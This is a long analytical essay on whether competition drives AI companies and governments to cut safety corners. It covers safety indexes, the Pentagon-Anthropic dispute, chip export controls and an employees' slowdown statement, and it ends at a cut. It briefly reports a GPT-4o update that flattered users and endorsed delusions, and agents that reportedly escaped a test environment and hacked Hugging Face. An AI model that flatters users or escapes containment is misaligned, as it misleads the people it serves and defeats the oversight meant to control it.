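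OpenAI ranks first under a method that measures what companies disclose. A company that publishes a lot can score well even if it rushed the work it describes, while one that protects its models well but says little about it scores badly. Companies may have good reasons not to tell thieves how their security works, which may partly explain that 17%. The low scores are better evidence that the public can't check the companies' promises than that the companies broke them.

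The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the index's summer 2025 grades for existential safety, which cover each company's preparations for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. A score of 4 is an A and a score of 1 is a D.

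| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | D− | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | F | 0.67 |
| Meta | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | F | 0.23 |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |

The average is 0.43. In the next edition, in December 2025, again no company did better than a D in this category.

These grades depend on what the experts think a company should have ready, and nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people. A low grade may therefore reflect an unsolved scientific problem as well as neglect. Comparing the companies is more useful, because all seven compete in the same industry and yet their scores range from 0 to 1. Competition therefore leaves managers some choice about how much safety work to do. Neither audit can measure how much better the companies would do without rivals.

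### Restraint and shared research

AI companies have also delayed or restricted releases out of caution, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

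Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did not prevent a race, because OpenAI started one a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. GPT-4's long testing came before competition became intense, and the reports of much shorter tests date from afterwards. This fits the idea that rivalry makes companies less cautious, though they also gained experience in those years and may have needed less time for testing. The delayed open-weight model is better evidence that companies can hold back under competition, since several Chinese companies were already publishing strong open-weight models.

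Rivals have also shared safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as deception and willingness to help with misuse, and both published the results. The models were already public, so the tests could not delay a launch. Companies also publish much of their safety research. Both examples fit the idea that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, at least where sharing gives away little commercial advantage.

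### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) thinks competition itself can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible and then lets market forces spread it. He says many recruits join because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. According to Amodei, once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

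He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is real and that his strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better if the most careful company leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

All of this comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from a reputation for safety. The best support from elsewhere is the spread of safety policies among competitors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it drew on the idea of responsible scaling policies, but credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing it.

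Companies were under pressure from government as well as from hiring at the time. The British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. California and the European Union have since made such documents mandatory for the largest developers, so a company that still publishes one in 2026 may just be obeying the law.

Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, the kind of event Amodei has in mind. After he left, OpenAI promised more time for testing, but less than a year later testers were reportedly getting only days. Losing him may have affected OpenAI's promises more than its conduct.

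Competition for researchers can spread cheap and visible safety practices, such as publishing a policy or paying for outside tests, much more easily than long delays. As a rough illustration, suppose a safety practice costs $20 million a year, and a company without it loses ten researchers whom it values at $5 million each. The company will copy the practice, because spending $20 million saves it $50 million. But if the practice is to hold back a new model for three months, which costs $1 billion in sales, the company would have to lose 200 such researchers before copying made sense.

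Looser rules can spread in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its policy that let it relax its safeguards if a rival was careless, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but nobody has shown that companies copied many of the good practices either. A fair test of Amodei's argument would be to list both the careful changes and the looser ones, then check whether companies copied the careful ones more often, and whether they did so sooner when they had lost recruits over them.

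### Other reasons for poor conduct

Some failures have simpler explanations than rivalry. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and withdrew it four days later. In its own analysis, OpenAI blamed a reward based on users' approval, which had weakened the main controls on accuracy, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. OpenAI also admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. Like the training in El and Zou's experiment, this failure of process did not require a competitor.

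The Raine complaint contains another example. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5% when the company later tested it in conversations of several turns. Another month of single-question tests would not have revealed the problem. Competition might explain why OpenAI had not developed a better test by May 2024, but so might a failure to foresee how people would use the product.

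Parts of the record are also consistent with overconfidence. The Post reported that employees expected GPT-4o to pass its catastrophic-risk tests, and a company that expects its model to pass will see little harm in compressing the schedule. Like the optimistic company in the race models, managers with this expectation would hurry even if their rivals offered to slow down.

The effects of competition are hard to separate from ordinary commercial haste. Software companies set launch dates and skip tests in every kind of market, and investors want growth even from a monopolist. One way to tell the difference would be to compare many launches. If a company normally tested for 30 days but cut this to 10 whenever a rival was about to launch, competition would be the likely cause. If it tested for 10 days every time, haste or confidence would explain it just as well. Companies would only have to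 publish when testing began and ended, which would reveal few secrets.

In April 2025 Altman defended quick releases on principle, saying that developers learn to make AI safe by putting it into the world and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Someone who believes this will release models early even without a rival, and will think of doing so as a safety policy. The approach worked with the flattering update, since users noticed the fault and OpenAI removed the update within days. But the approach doesn't protect against a failure that does its damage before anyone can respond, and it becomes riskier as models grow more capable.

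## How states and militaries have behaved

Like companies, governments can justify hurrying AI development by pointing to their rivals. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI down, saying that China would catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The United States and China compete over several things, not the single prize his remark implies, and coming second is much worse in some of them than in others.

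### Four contests

The contest to build the most capable model is closest to what Trump described. American developers are months ahead and have far more computing power. In February 2026 Amazon forecast investment of about $200 billion for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, much of it for data centres. A year earlier, China's Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. But these companies expect to sell much of that computing power to customers, so their spending is weak evidence that either government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

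The United States wants to keep the best AI chips away from Chinese developers, but this conflicts with its aim of keeping Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers. China wants to make its own chips. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

China's clearest public targets are for adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country that falls two years behind in adoption loses some growth but can still adopt AI later, so competition over adoption gives a government little reason to risk a catastrophe.

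The American military has been the most open about trading caution for speed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, later said that new AI tools would help American forces keep an "unfair advantage", according to TechSpot. China's armed forces also plan for what they call intelligentised warfare, but they don't publish what they spend on it. An army that finds its targets an hour after the enemy does may lose the battle, so falling behind in military AI can be very dangerous even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

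### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Some Americans think the contest over AI models will decide all the other contests. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is in such a race, citing its public statements and conduct, and the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

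Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made a narrower objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast, and AI was then less than 1% of the American defence budget. But Scharre still feared that militaries would rush AI into service without enough testing because each would worry that its rivals were doing so, and Hegseth's strategy fits that fear well.

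The sceptics' case has gaps. China's public actions would reveal little about a secret programme, just as the Soviet Union's revealed little about its anthrax work. Some Chinese companies also talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the ultimate goal in September 2025, though this does not show that the Chinese government plans to pursue it.

If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, they would overtake an American industry that stopped alone for a year, even if they weren't racing and only continued their ordinary commercial work. Showing that China is not racing therefore weakens the case for speeding up, but it doesn't make stopping alone easier.

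Talk of an AI race could still create one. It has already affected American policy, since officials cite China when they argue against regulation, but its effect on China's is harder to show. In September a Chinese spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", but China was also responding to years of American restrictions on chips. If China's published goals shifted from adopting AI to reaching superintelligence first, that would be much better evidence that American talk of a race was helping to create one.

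### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Nvidia designed slower chips to fit the rules, and the government tightened the rules in 2023 to cover those chips.

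A simple calculation shows how the controls could lengthen a lead. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. A country with one seventh of its rival's computing power would then reach each level about 21 months later, and a country with two sevenths would reach it about 14 months later. Halving China's computing power would therefore add about seven and a half months to the American lead. The actual lead is shorter than 21 months, probably because followers copy methods and can concentrate their chips on a few large projects.

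Extra months improve safety only if the leader spends them on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for alignment work and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither start a preventive war nor refuse the terms. It also assumes the US government would want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration.

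The other objection is that the controls make the rivalry worse. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and of several rare earths in 2025. It has also pushed its companies to buy Chinese chips. In the model of Stafford and his colleagues, a laggard close behind the leader becomes more dangerous as its enmity grows, so a policy that adds seven months to the lead could still raise the risk if it also increases enmity. Still, the controls seem to hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The tradeoff looks better for the United States the longer China needs to make comparable chips.

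The United States has not applied its export controls on chips consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government taking a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues see decisions like this as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. It may instead have been putting the market for chips ahead of the contest for the best model.

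### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

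According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei then argued that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon maintained that the government, not a contractor, decides how to use a weapon or a tool within the law. It also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used, so it is better evidence about capture than about racing.

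On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic did not give in by 27 February, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential, although the first implied that it was a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

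The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and accused the company of "selfishness" that put American lives at risk. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close". Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

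A supplier that refuses a customer's terms normally loses only the contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The threat of such losses gave other AI companies a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, even if no rival wanted their contracts.

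### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

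OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control. Much of that policy is the Pentagon's own, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its rules. OpenAI is better able to check for violations than Anthropic was, because its models run only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety software. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its terms technically. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater".

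On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. A July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google's deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" (Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*). Warren's office complains in the letter that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails, so the public can't tell whether the other companies obtained limits like OpenAI's.

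### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had it, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, but wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

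The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes. Lin had applied a law about sabotage and subversion by an adversary, while the D.C. Circuit considered a broader law that covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that a good motive is no defence under this law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

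The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, the government can punish a contractor for refusing its demands as well as stop buying from it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks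 a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it supplies critical technology and keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. But Anthropic's two limits would have restrained the government where a powerful AI could weaken voters' control over their government, the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

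### Did the refusal only pass the work on?

The evidence from contracts supports the claim that someone else will do the work if one company won't. Hegseth said he had other vendors. One of them signed within hours, and eight had signed by early May. An Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract also switched to a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

It is much less certain that the refusal made no difference to the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human control. There is no public evidence that any replacement model has been used for either. OpenAI's red lines cover both uses, as Anthropic's do, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI might have asked for these limits anyway, or it might have needed them because Anthropic's refusal had made the subject public. Drafts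 of the contract from before and after 26 February would help settle this.

Claude was also hard to replace quickly. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. In April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the White House discussed working with the company, and news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. A supplier with a clearly better product can refuse some terms and still keep some of the business, at least until its rivals catch up.

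Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies signed with the Pentagon. A joint refusal would have been stronger, because Hegseth could not have used one company against another if all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits. He could still have tried to compel them under the Defense Production Act.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The programme continued without Google, and Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, later took over much of the work.

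Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

Google clearly gave up a limit it had pledged to keep and cited rivalry between states, but this is weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause. Google also wanted to sell cloud computing to the government, and its competitors had made no such pledge. The stated reason doesn't quite fit the change either, since a company can help democracies stay ahead in AI without building weapons.

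### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir's Maven system has since become a tool for choosing targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

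A thousand targets in a day is more than 40 an hour, but the speed alone doesn't prove that nobody checked them. If each target took one person ten minutes to check, seven people working at any one time could check them all. The checks would still fail if the reviewers relied on the same outdated information as the software.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame, according to press accounts citing American officials. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

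The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, and what should change depends on the cause. If an old map listed the school as a military building, an analyst working slowly with the same map could have made the same mistake. If someone raised a doubt but the pace of targeting left no time to check it, speed was part of the cause. Even then, Iran was not a rival in AI, so the pressure for speed could have come from the war itself rather than from competition over AI.

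## What insiders, experts and the public say

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies described the pressure to hurry, which outsiders to a company or an army usually have to guess at.

### The employees' statement

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

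A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed.

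The employees had some support from their companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

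The statement is direct evidence that insiders see a collective action problem, because it describes one and people at competing companies signed it. Some added comments that went further. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to make all the AI labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, but had seen it pressure labs to cut corners on safety. Neither gave an example that outsiders could check.

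Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' words fit a stag hunt just as well, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same. Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all know that the others want to slow down too. If the situation is a stag hunt, the statement could help just by raising each side's trust in the others. That would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing ahead even if the others slow down.

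### What the signatories would do if rivals stopped

Signing does not commit anyone to slowing down, and few of the signatories could order their company to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but that they wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

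The letter's wording also attracted people who disagree with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to either the recent hack or human extinction. Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have won fewer signatures.

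Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, since some of the signatories work in other parts of Google. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the text. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people. The list therefore shows that the worry is common among leaders of the field, but it doesn't show what the average employee thinks.

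Critics questioned the signatories' motives and judgment. The AI Daily Brief listed accusations of regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the companies they regulate), virtue signalling and naivety about China, and the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The signatories may have had financial reasons both to oppose and to support a slowdown. Many AI employees own shares in their company, which might lose value if growth slowed. But a joint slowdown could also protect a leading company from its challengers and save it billions in computing costs. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture.

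Some signatories also fear capture. Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that only a select few could use.

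Companies' actions when slowing down would hurt them are better evidence than the statements their staff sign. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It did not wait for its rivals, so a company can slow down alone, at least partially and after an accident. Pausing for a long time to prevent an accident would be much harder.

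*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that would reveal more about what employees want. Researchers would promise to leave capability work for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs made the same promise. If someone refused even on those terms, it would be hard to argue that competition was their only reason for continuing. Signing would still commit people to little if nobody expected the pledge to reach the required number, so the last few signatures before the threshold would be the most informative.

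### Why OpenAI's founders started a competitor

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails in which the founders explained their motives. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and that he, Musk and three others should decide how to do so when it was not obvious.

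Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026, testifying that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

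OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google, but it soon behaved like a competitor. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate rivals than to underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency", according to emails that OpenAI published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). A developer that follows Musk's rule will tend to see a race whether or not there is one, as American officials did during the missile gap. By July 2017, 19 months after its founding, OpenAI had started planning for dominance of its own. Ilya Sutskever wrote that month that it needed the best AI results every year and should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

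The founders then began to fear the same thing of each other. During negotiations over a profit-making arm, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew. But Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children.

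Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Both men have said they did not want any one person to control AGI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). So two people can share this fear and still run rival companies, because each trusts himself more than he trusts the other.

The founders also saw the danger of racing. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

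Fear that a rival would abuse the power of AGI can start a race even if nobody is greedy. Suppose a founder values a good outcome at 100 if their own lab builds AGI, at 40 if Google does, because Google might abuse the power, and at 0 if there is a disaster. Google alone would run a 10% risk of disaster, so staying out is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. If the founder's lab enters, it has an even chance of winning, but the race raises the risk to 30%. Entering is then worth 0.7 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 49, so the founder enters and triples the risk of disaster. For someone who trusts both labs equally and values either one's success at 100, the founder's entry lowers the expected value of the future from 90 to 70.

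In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this founder has an enmity of 0.6 towards Google. The fear may be justified, and a second lab does make a monopoly less likely. But the founder would enter even if the race raised the risk of disaster to 48%.

Emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence of motive than testimony from 2026, because the founders wrote them before they had a lawsuit to win. The emails may still be slanted, since Altman was seeking support from Musk, who already feared Google, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish in 2024. The May 2026 verdict doesn't clarify the founders' motives, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026) and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

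### Surveys of researchers and other experts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not mean falling behind rivals. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

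Many researchers in 2023 therefore did not want to slow down even if everyone else did, so rivalry was not the obstacle for them. But the survey predates the advances that alarmed the 2026 signatories, and only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

The same researchers agreed much more about the risk of a few people capturing AI's benefits or power. About 71% thought the possibility of AI worsening inequality, by benefiting some people far more than others, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

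The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy specialists what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI. If they are right, the institutions that the employees have asked for help may be unable to give it. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, found that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Both surveys asked for forecasts, and someone who expects a loss of control may still want their own country to develop advanced AI first.

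### What the public wants

Most Americans say they prefer safety to speed. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% therefore gave both answers, and Gallup didn't ask them to choose between safety rules and a US lead.

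Two further questions would separate the people who want to slow down only jointly from those who would do it alone:

- Should the United States slow down if China does the same?
- Should it slow down if China does not?

Someone who supports slowing down only if China does too has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, while someone who opposes it whatever China does has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. A single question about slowing down doesn't separate the two groups, and the result depends on what each respondent imagines China doing.

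*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the newest American poll, from the AI Policy Institute, a policy group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. They preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. How the options are presented can affect such a result, because people often pick the middle one when the others sound extreme. To make the questions fairer, the institute paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them and asked several questions in more than one form. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, about what a random sample of 540 people would give.

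Experts and the public differ most about who will gain. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. It found that 76% of the experts expected to benefit, while 24% of the public expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Experts may understand the technology better, but many earn their living from it. Neither group's expectations show who will gain, although people who expect to lose have less reason to support a race on their country's behalf.

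Attitudes vary widely between countries. Pew found in spring 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2024 found that 83% of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and prosperous than the country's population. People can also like AI products and still want strict safety rules, so these figures don't show that the Chinese public would oppose a joint slowdown.

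People who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may still pay for the newest model. They may be sincere, because cancelling one subscription wouldn't slow AI development and would leave them with a worse tool than their colleagues have. Their votes on a law that bound every company would be a better guide to what they want, though voters rarely choose a candidate because of a single issue.

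## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

If a company that wants slower progress holds back alone, it gives something up but barely slows the industry, much like someone cancelling a single subscription. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American AI companies talked openly about holding back together. Their statements and actions since then are some of the best evidence of how far rivals will restrain themselves before a law forces them to.

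### What prompted it

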